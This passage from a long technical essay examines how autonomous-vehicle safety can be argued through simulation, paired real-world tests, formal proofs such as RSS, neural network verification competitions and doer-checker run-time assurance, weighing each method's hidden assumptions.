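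Engineers also have to measure $p(x)$ to calculate the weights. If they believe that sharp cut-ins happen on one trip in 100,000 and the true rate is three times as high, the estimated risk from cut-ins is a third of what it should be. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* points out that simulation does not reduce the road miles needed to observe rare events. To measure the frequency of an event that happens once in a million miles to within 20 per cent, a company needs about 96 sightings, or about 96 million miles of driving. Ordinary cars with human drivers can collect most of these miles, which is far more practical than using an unproven robotaxi.

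Frequencies measured around human drivers may still be wrong for a robotaxi. Other drivers cut in more often when a cautious car leaves a long gap in front of it. The company would have to correct the weights with data from its own fleet, and correct them again if an update changed how closely the car follows others.

### Comparing simulated and real results

Simulation results can mislead engineers in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and it can put a dangerous car on the road. A false alarm occurs when the car fails only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time.

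Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both. In their scenario, a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the pause. In about 2 per cent of the versions, the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's, which they counted as unsafe.

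They then chose seven cases and repeated them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track that the simulator had reproduced in detail:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 9 |
| Clearly safe (2 cases) | 5 | 5 |

The simulator was good at finding unsafe cases. A random case had a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe in simulation, but when the cases selected using the simulator were run on a track, five of the eight runs were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy.

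The 14 agreements in 15 safe runs are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the runs are independent, one disagreement in 15 is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 28 per cent. Moreover, 1,268 cases passed in simulation and only 26 failed. If one in 15 of the passes were unsafe in reality, they would include about 85 dangerous cases, against about 16 among the failures. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the one disagreement came from a case chosen for being close to unsafe. But when nearly every case passes, a small rate of wrong passes can account for most of the dangerous cases.

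In that one case, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real car came within 1.94 metres. When Fremont and colleagues fed timings recorded on the track into the simulator, the simulated car still took a sharper turn than the real one. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

A later experiment shows where such differences come from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives at several degrees of realism. They tested two driving systems. One was a single neural network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software for detecting obstacles by lidar (which measures distances with light), planning a path and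 following it. The table gives the number of failed runs, meaning that the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

| Test | Reality | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensors, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and after a bend, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Obstacles on and after a bend, camera network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
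| Unfamiliar room, camera network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

On an easier course, neither system failed in any setting, so the pure simulation results matched reality. They were wrong in both directions only on the harder course.

The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulator also had an obvious steering error: its car turned left in a circle with a radius 45 per cent too small. Yet with perfect obstacle data, the simulated and real paths were only about 25 centimetres apart, so correcting the steering would have changed the result little. These few runs with a model car do not give a failure rate for professional simulators, but they suggest that it is risky to judge a simulator by its most visible error.

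Of the 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. More realistic images may not change how the car behaves, while a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time. The survey recommends publishing paired tests, in which the same scenario is run in simulation and with a real car, and reporting all four combinations of pass and fail.

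Waabi, a company developing driverless trucks, uses paired tests commercially. It recreates real drives in its simulator and measures how far the truck's simulated path departs from the real one. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that enough such pairs prove "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". On its website, Waabi reports an average realism score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator. Comparing what the truck does is much better than comparing how the images look, but an average is the wrong summary for a safety case. If one drive in 500 is dangerous and the simulator gets all of those drives completely wrong, the average can still be 99.8 per cent. Waabi also cannot run paired tests on the crashes it most wants to know about, because it has few real ones.

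Paired tests can make even an inaccurate simulator useful. Suppose engineers want the average gap that a car keeps from pedestrians. They measure it in a few real tests, simulate the same tests, and also simulate a very large number of others. They can then estimate the real average as

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} - \beta\,(\bar{x} - \mu_{\text{sim}})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average in the real tests, $\bar{x}$ the average in their simulated copies, $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ the average over all simulations, and $\beta$ the amount by which the real gap tends to change when the simulated gap changes by one metre. If the simulator makes every gap two metres too long, $\bar{x}$ and $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ are both two metres too long and the error cancels. When simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.9, about 19 real tests do the work of 100. Sim2Val, a method in the 2026 survey, builds on this idea.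 It suits quantities that every test produces, such as gaps and braking distances. For deaths it offers almost nothing, because the few real tests would contain none.

### The pesticide paradox

Once programmers have fixed every bug that a set of tests can detect, repeating those tests will not reveal the bugs that remain. The software tester Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, by analogy with the insects that a pesticide fails to kill.

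Suppose a car fails in 5 per cent of the scenarios a simulator can generate. Engineers run a fixed suite of 1,000 scenarios, see about 50 failures, and work on the car until it passes them all. If they fixed the underlying causes, the car may now be nearly free of faults. If each repair helped only in the scenario that prompted it, the car still fails in about 5 per cent of scenarios outside the suite. The car passes the whole suite in both cases. Running 1,000 new scenarios would distinguish them, with hardly any failures in the first case and about 50 in the second.

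Developers often repair a neural network by training it on the scenarios it failed, but the network may learn the wrong thing from them. If simulated pedestrians always step out from behind the same white van, the network may learn to brake for white vans. It will then pass the original suite and any new scenarios from the same simulator, because they contain the same van. New test cases are therefore not enough if they share the quirks of the training cases.

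A company can guard against this by reserving scenarios from a different source, such as reconstructions of real incidents, and keeping them away from the people who train the network. The reserved scenarios become weaker evidence each time the team sees the result and retrains in response, because they have then influenced the network. As with the school buses, 3,000 passes in a row support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 only if the scenarios are unused, and passing the same 3,000 on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence.

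### Simulators that are themselves learned

Until recently, engineers built virtual worlds by hand or reconstructed them from recorded drives. They can now also use a world model, a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would pick up next, given what the car does. Examples include Wayve's GAIA, Nvidia's Cosmos and the model Waymo announced in February 2026.

The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data for its own sensors as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the other road users, or send the car down a different route from the one it took. Reconstructions of recorded drives break down visually when the new route strays too far from the old one, whereas the world model generates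 the parts of the scene that the cameras didn't record.

This addresses the blind spot directly, because engineers can now simulate situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo has driven very little in snow on real roads, so being able to test in it at all is valuable.

The simulator is now a learned component too, so the doubts about such components apply to it. There may be no real lidar recording of an elephant to compare with the simulated one. If the car stops for the simulated elephant, the engineers still don't know whether it would stop for a real one. Even if the simulation looks realistic, the driving network may react to details that people overlook. A realistic image of snow also doesn't show how far the car will slide, so engineers need a separate model of the tyres and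 the road to predict that.

Generated worlds can also develop errors as a simulation runs. A conventional simulator keeps a list of every object, including a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, but a model that generates images may drop that pedestrian from the scene. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, and has built a more efficient version for them. Such errors can affect both how the car drives and how engineers judge the result. To decide whether the car hit someone, engineers need to know where that person was, and the generated scene may not match the layout they asked for.

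The simulator and the driving software may share mistakes. If engineers train both on recordings from the same fleet, and the recordings contain no trams, the simulator will rarely generate a tram, so the car will rarely be tested on one. Genie 3's broader training makes such gaps less likely in the simulated camera images. It gives less assurance about the simulated lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements.

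A safety case that relies on a world model needs a separate argument that the model is valid. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that matching recorded drives is not enough, because the car may depart from the recorded path. They suggest checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, using data that neither the simulator nor the car was trained on. Waymo could do this for flooded lanes, which its cars have encountered, by generating the same scenes and comparing the cars' decisions in simulation with those on the road, but it cannot do this for tornadoes. Written instructions also don't include how often a scene occurs, so generating a thousand tornadoes adds nothing to an estimate of risk until somebody works out how often robotaxis encounter one.

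### Finding faults and comparing versions

Many engineers would reply that they use simulation to find faults and to check that an update is better than its predecessor, rather than to calculate a crash rate. Both uses need weaker premises.

One reproducible failure is enough to show that a fault exists, even without complete coverage or correct weights, and engineers can check on a track whether the failure is real. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how productive a systematic search can be. They divided driving into following a road, merging and crossing a junction. For each, they used the car's braking and acceleration to calculate the tightest situations in which it could still respond safely, such as entering a junction with another car approaching and a third just beyond it. They ran these tests on four open-source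 autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators.

All four autopilots had major defects, including collisions, software failures and breaches of traffic rules. The accidents happened mainly when an autopilot stopped waiting and committed to crossing because it had overestimated what the car could do. Random simulation would probably have missed many of these defects because they appear only at particular combinations of speed and distance. A safe response existed in every test, so impossible situations do not explain the failures.

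Li and colleagues go further and argue that a car that passes the most critical tests will also pass the easier ones, so far fewer tests are needed. This is reasonable for an autopilot that follows consistent rules but doubtful for one with learned parts, which may cope with a hard case and fail in an easier one. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the pedestrian's timing and the car's failures. In Li and colleagues' method, the simulator also gives the autopilot a description of the scene, so the tests provide little evidence about perception.

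It is easier to compare two versions of a system when both run on the same scenarios. Suppose the old version fails in 40 of 10,000 difficult scenarios and the new one in 50. If the engineers had used a different set for each version, a difference of this size could easily be luck. With the same set, they can see that both versions fail in 38 scenarios, the new one alone in 12 and the old one alone in 2. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven only about 1 per cent of the time. On the road, Waymo could not reliably detect such an increase in its fleet's injury crashes within two months, and by then the update would already have caused the extra crashes.

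An error in the simulator does little harm here if it affects both versions equally, but more if the versions differ in the part that the simulator gets wrong. On the model car's hard course, the modular system never failed in simulation and the camera network failed every time, so a team choosing between them would have picked the modular system. In reality, the modular system failed in half its runs and the camera network in none. Two releases of the same software usually have more in common than these two systems, but a retrained perception network could cause the same kind of reversal.

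The engineers can protect themselves by track-testing the 14 scenarios on which the old and new versions disagree. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 14 scenarios would take about three working weeks.

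## Arguing from formal proof

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system satisfies a stated property. Road tests and simulations sample situations, so a car can still fail in one that nobody sampled. A proof covers every case the model describes, which makes it attractive for ruling out failures that testing would take thousands of years to reveal.

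Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe what a verification tool needs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment and a property $\Phi$. The tool tries to establish that

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

which means that the system, running in that environment, always satisfies the property. If it doesn't, the tool typically returns a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails. For an emergency brake, $S$ might be the braking software and the car, $E$ the road and everyone on it, and $\Phi$ the requirement to keep a safe distance from all of them.

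A company that wants to conclude "the car is safe" from such a theorem needs four further premises:

1. The model matches the machine, including its compiled code, its chips and its brakes.
2. The property captures what people mean by safety.
3. The assumptions about the environment hold wherever the car drives.
4. The proof tool is sound, which means that it never accepts a false statement as proved.

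Ariane 5 was lost after a number in its navigation software overflowed. Engineers could have proved that this number would never overflow at any velocity Ariane 4 could reach. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the loss, because Ariane 5 flew faster than the velocities the proof covered.

### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, is the best-known attempt to make driving provably safe. It consists of rules for keeping a safe distance and for responding when that distance is lost. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) restated the basic rules in precise mathematics for cars on a straight road.

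The rule for following another car starts from a worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The following car takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, but perhaps only gently. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

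Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

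Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The gap must then be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

Now suppose the sensors report 20 m/s for the car ahead, but it is really doing 15. It would stop in 14 metres instead of 25, so the gap should be about 51 metres, but the following car keeps only 40. If the car ahead brakes hard and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the following car hits it at about 9 m/s, or 34 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars that keep the correct distance, and the following car didn't. The error was in perception, which the proof did not cover.

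The other values in the formula matter just as much:

| What differs from the example | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead is doing 15 m/s | 51.3 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The following car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 65.4 m |

If designers chose values that allow for all of these at once, the car would stay about 102 metres behind the one in front, more than five seconds at that speed, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The values in an RSS proof are therefore a compromise between caution and usable driving. Designers cannot prove which values are right, but writing them down lets a regulator argue about whether 8 m/s² is enough.

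When someone cuts in and leaves too short a gap, the car behind is not at fault. Under RSS, that car has its response time to react, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder while the situation remains dangerous. A car that always does this may still be in a crash, but under the rules it is never to blame, which is a narrower property than safety. In the San Francisco crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, a rule about blame would probably have cleared the robotaxi of the first impact, but it would not have covered the decision to pull over with the pedestrian underneath.

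A property can also be too easy to satisfy. A parked car never runs into the car ahead, so Roohi and colleagues also ask for proofs of liveness, which generally means that a system eventually does something useful. A proof that covers only collisions would not have ruled out robotaxis stopping in front of fire crews, as happened in San Francisco.

The original RSS proofs were done by hand, some only in outline. While restating the rules, Roohi and colleagues found several problems, including a minimum distance that could shrink almost to zero. The original rules also assumed that every car always knows every other car's exact speed. Roohi and colleagues allowed for delayed observations but left measurement errors to a harder version of the problem. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could express the rules in full. That was in 2018, but "provably safe" may still refer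 to a few pages of algebra that no computer has checked.

### Three assumptions about the world

RSS shares its dependence on good inputs with most proofs about moving machines. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, work on such proofs themselves and identify three assumptions that break down in real autonomous systems:

- Known state: the system knows where the relevant objects are, at least to within some error.
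- Known behaviour: the designer has a complete model of what the vehicle and everyone around it might do.
- Known physics: the designer can predict accurately enough how each action changes positions and speeds.

Their example is a car that must not pass a stop sign. The car is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and the sign is at $m$. The car can brake at $b$, accelerate at up to $A$, and revise its decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

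$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v)$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and make a decision every tenth of a second may accelerate only if the sign is at least 14 metres away. A computer can check the proof that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign, however long it drives and whichever permitted action it chooses at each step.

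However, no sensor measures $m$, so the car has to find the sign in a camera image and work out the sign's position. If it misses the sign, it has no value of $m$ to put into the rule and may accelerate through the junction without detecting any violation.

The assumption of known behaviour is easy to satisfy for a stop sign but hard to satisfy for people. The model need not specify which way a pedestrian will walk, but it must include everything the pedestrian might do. If it leaves out running, the proof does not apply to a child chasing a ball. If it lets every pedestrian sprint into the road at any moment, the car has to crawl past every bus stop. Seshia and colleagues argue more generally that a very permissive model of the environment is usually acceptable when verifying a computer chip, but in traffic it produces so many unrealistic counterexamples that verification becomes useless.

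The assumption that the physics is known fails when the tyres are on ice. A car can partly guard against this by comparing its predicted and actual motion as it drives, and keeping a longer gap if it slows less than expected. But it will detect the problem only when it brakes, and by then it may need more grip than the ice provides.

Fulton and colleagues still consider pessimism premature. Researchers have proved that an adaptive cruise control keeps all the cars on a road apart indefinitely, with similar proofs for aircraft collision avoidance, quadcopters and the European Train Control System. Within its model, a verified controller removes one source of doubt completely. Unlike a fleet's mileage record, the proof also remains valid when engineers retrain the perception network, because it does not depend on the network's weights.

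The researchers tried to go further with FOSSIL, which learned to play the Atari game Road Runner from the pixels on the screen. Separate software located the car and the coyote by matching small reference pictures to the screen, and a monitor blocked moves that would break the safety rules. In a second version, the program learned the effects of its actions and built its own constraints, which were far better than the ones the researchers had written in advance. These experiments were exploratory. As the researchers acknowledge, nothing guaranteed that the matching was robust, even though each object in the game always looks much the same.

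### Verifying a neural network

Since perception is the weak point, engineers can try to prove properties of the network itself. They specify a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, then use a tool to try to show that every input in the region produces an output with that property.

A toy network illustrates the two main techniques. It has one input, $x$, between −1 and 1. One unit computes $\max(0, x)$, another computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the output is their sum. The engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The first technique, calculating bounds layer by layer, is fast. Each unit is between 0 and 1, so the sum is between 0 and 2. This is correct but too loose, because it doesn't account for the two units never both being 1. The tool then uses the second technique and splits the input region at zero. In each half one unit is always 0, so the sum is at most 1, which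 proves the property.

Exact search keeps splitting the region until it has decided every part. With 300 such units, each either zero or active, it may have to consider up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a 91-digit number. Good tools avoid almost all of them by using bounds to show that most units cannot change state within a given part.

The standard test case for formal proofs about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to issue its turn advisories. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write down properties that make sense to a pilot. For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and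 flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 queries. The first tools took from seconds to days per query, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now decided all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter in which the network breaks the property, so engineers can examine it and judge how much it matters.

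Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The year before there had been eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results on four of the benchmarks show what makes a query hard:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
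|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Distance to a car in a generated image | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Only one query remained undecided in the set that includes the network with 68 million parameters, while a fifth of the queries on much smaller photograph classifiers remained undecided. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the photograph task, had left out images that a simpler method could verify, so that fifth overstates how hard an average image is to verify. Still, the number of inputs that can vary seems to matter at least as much as the size of the network. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of its queries allow only a single pixel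 to change.

Networks for driving are even harder to verify. To make verifying an object detector feasible, the competition used a much smaller version that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in recent perception systems, have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but it becomes less accurate. One such network correctly labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs in ten classes. For 66 per cent, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, correctly labelled 57 per cent and was provably correct under such changes for 35 per cent. These are respectable research results,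 but a pedestrian detector with such figures would be unusable.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A more basic obstacle than slow tools is specifying the property to be proved. A car maker wants to prove that the network reports a pedestrian in every image containing one, but a verification tool needs the set of those images defined mathematically. Anyone who could write that definition would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and would not need the network. Seshia and colleagues consider a formal definition of each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible". ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs arrive as distances and angles, after another system has found the intruder.

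Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled, let every pixel change slightly, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. This is useful because slight noise can make a network miss a pedestrian, and the proof rules that out for that photograph.

The proof covers very little beyond that photograph. In Seshia and colleagues' example, a camera image has 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, or 1.8 million values, and the number of possible images has more than four million digits. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by far more than the proof allows, and the new image needs a separate proof. Proving that an output is robust also doesn't show that it is correct. SMIRK's detector and its veto often missed the construction worker, and a tool could in principle prove that such a miss persists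 under every small change to the image.

One way round this is to generate the images with a second network. In the competition's car-distance task, a generator turns a requested distance and four other numbers into an image, and the tool checks that the distance read from the image matches the requested one. Another task does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. There, the generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The input region is small and has a physical meaning, so engineers can state a sensible property and often prove or disprove it.

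But the theorem holds only for images that the generator can draw. If the generator's training images contained no snow, the proof doesn't cover snowy taxiways, just as a simulator can't reveal failures in situations it can't produce. Unlike simulation, the proof covers every image the generator can draw, not just a sample.

### Limits on perception error

Engineers who cannot prove that perception is correct can specify limits for its errors. They prove that the controller is safe if the errors stay within those limits, then look for separate evidence that they do. This is an assume-guarantee contract, a standard way to split up large proofs.

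Allowing for perception error increases the following distance only modestly. Suppose the perception system is guaranteed to measure the speed of the car ahead to within 1 m/s and the gap to within 1 metre. If it measures the speed as 20 m/s, the following car plans for 19 m/s and adds a metre to the required gap, so it keeps about 44 metres instead of 40. As long as the perception contract and the other assumptions hold, it will not hit the car ahead.

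Perception errors are not always small. A network can miss a grey lorry against a grey sky entirely, and a limit on the error in its speed estimates does not cover that failure. The contract has to include a guarantee such as "perception detects every vehicle within 60 metres", and proving it would require a formal definition of a vehicle. In 2020 Seshia and colleagues wrote that no theory of such contracts existed yet for AI-based systems, partly because it may be impossible to specify a perception component formally.

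Evidence for the contract therefore has to be statistical. Engineers can use one method, conformal prediction, without knowing how the network works. They record the network's error in 999 cases drawn from the same conditions as the next case. The chance that the next error is larger than all 999 is then at most one in 1,000. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, uses a version of this method for networks too large for its exact methods, so the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

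Exceeding the error limit once in 1,000 measurements is far too often for a system that takes ten measurements a second, since it permits an error above the limit every 100 seconds on average. The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change, so a limit measured in summer may not hold in the first snow. Errors also come in runs, because whatever causes an error in one camera image is usually still there in the next.

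Proof and statistics can then be combined. If the controller cannot crash while all its assumptions hold, every crash requires at least one assumption to fail:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{perception error too large}) + P(\text{another assumption fails})$$

This improves on counting crashes, because cars with human drivers can measure perception errors whenever they follow another vehicle. But to use the inequality to claim a rate as low as the human death rate, about one in 3.7 million hours, a company would still have to show that serious perception errors are at least that rare, which takes about 11 million hours without such an error.

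The company could set a weaker requirement by arguing that an error is harmless unless the car ahead brakes hard at the same moment. If the error and the braking were independent, it could multiply their probabilities. But thick fog might both make the car ahead brake hard for an obstacle and hide that car from the camera.

### When the verifier is wrong

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit arithmetic that graphics chips commonly use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers, and different chips add them in different orders, so their results differ slightly. A tool may therefore prove that a score always stays just above a threshold, while the car's computer calculates a score just below it. Researchers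 have used this discrepancy to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had certified them.

Rounding can also make the tool's own bounds wrong. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that any error makes the result too cautious. This takes extra care and computing time. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, guarantees this rounding for calculations on ordinary processors.

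Even the judges of the competition have struggled with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification slightly. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle both could count as correct. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to fit the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by less than 0.0001 still scores, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the program they use to run the networks.

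Verification tools have ordinary bugs as well. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, with between 1 and 955 such errors each. The highest total came largely from a last-minute bug in how one tool wrote out its counterexamples. A bug of that kind does not make an unsafe network look safe, as a false proof would, but the published totals do not separate the two kinds of error. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

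A company that relies on one of these tools can reduce the risk by running two tools that work differently, and by proving a slightly stronger property than it needs, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. The competition also includes queries with known answers, some with counterexamples hidden from the usual searches. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

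### Software proofs written by AI

Proofs about conventional software already work this way, but until recently they took too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

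The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude and the engineers turned the expected outcome of such tests into theorems. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It also repaired bugs it found along the way.

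Nobody has to trust Claude that the proof is correct, because the core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, examined every step and would have rejected a wrong one. This check matters because no person could review the result, which *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts at a billion lines.

AI has also become good at writing the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the neural network competition. It decided 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and is not on the list of tools with incorrect results.

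Proofs that take little effort help a robotaxi company considerably. Koopman and Wagner found undersized arrays in autonomous vehicle software, and proofs of this kind can rule out the resulting memory errors for every permitted input. The proofs would not catch the clocks that ran backwards unless someone had written a property about time.

The other premises need as much work as before. The model in Anthropic's proofs is a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Driving software runs many programs at once on graphics chips, so engineers would first need trustworthy models of that concurrency and hardware. The property proved, "does not crash", was also unusually easy to find, because it suits almost any program and the existing tests already expressed it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue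 that writing specifications and choosing models are now the bottleneck. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that work, but the libraries support their claim, since a proof that an image decoder never crashes doesn't show that it decodes the image correctly.

AI can also help with specifications. It can propose hundreds of candidate properties for a braking controller, and engineers can reject the wrong ones far faster than they could have written the list. This should lead to better proofs about brakes, route planners and other parts whose correct behaviour people can describe. AI will not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian. A larger model could judge which images contain pedestrians, but its judgement would also come from training data, so the company would still need evidence that it recognises construction workers.

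## Safety layers and combined arguments

A company that cannot make any single safety argument strong enough can either design the car so that safety depends on a small part that engineers can verify, or support the same claim with several kinds of evidence.

### A simple checker for a complex doer

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. Then the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

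*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the incident to introduce a design that Koopman and colleagues call doer and checker. A complex doer proposes actions, and a simpler, trusted checker blocks the unsafe ones. The doer in this case was a person, but it could also be a neural network.

The checker has to act while it can still prevent a collision. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour cannot stop in time, however hard it brakes. The checker can therefore use a rule like Fulton and colleagues' rule for stop signs. It passes on the doer's command if the car will still be able to stop in time at the next check, and otherwise it brakes. This rule does not depend on how the doer chose the command, so engineers don't have to verify the checker again when they retrain the doer. That is especially useful for a fleet that receives a new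 network every three months.

The doer's quality still matters. Suppose it proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one such proposal in 10,000. The car then does something dangerous once in 10 million hours. If retraining makes the doer propose dangerous actions a hundred times as often, the car will also do something dangerous a hundred times as often, even though the checker hasn't changed. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that a checker is no substitute for some confidence in the doer.

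Auto GCAS handles a hazard that is unusually easy to avoid. The ground doesn't move, and maps record its height, so an aircraft that knows its own position can locate the ground without recognising anything. The aircraft normally has empty sky to escape into, and an unconscious pilot could not override the recovery.

Cars rarely have such a dependable fallback. Braking is usually the best option, but it can cause a crash on a busy freeway, and stopped robotaxis have blocked fire crews. After a collision in San Francisco, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which is normally a sensible response.

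The checker must also cover every hazard that the doer could cause. If the checker only prevents collisions with the vehicle ahead, the company still has to argue that the doer will stop at red lights.

### Overruling the checker

Simple checkers tend to be cautious. To keep the calculation easy, a checker might require a wide margin around every obstacle, and so block the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. The doer has a more detailed picture of the scene and could drive through safely. Designers are then tempted to have the checker accept the doer's assessment that the manoeuvre is safe.

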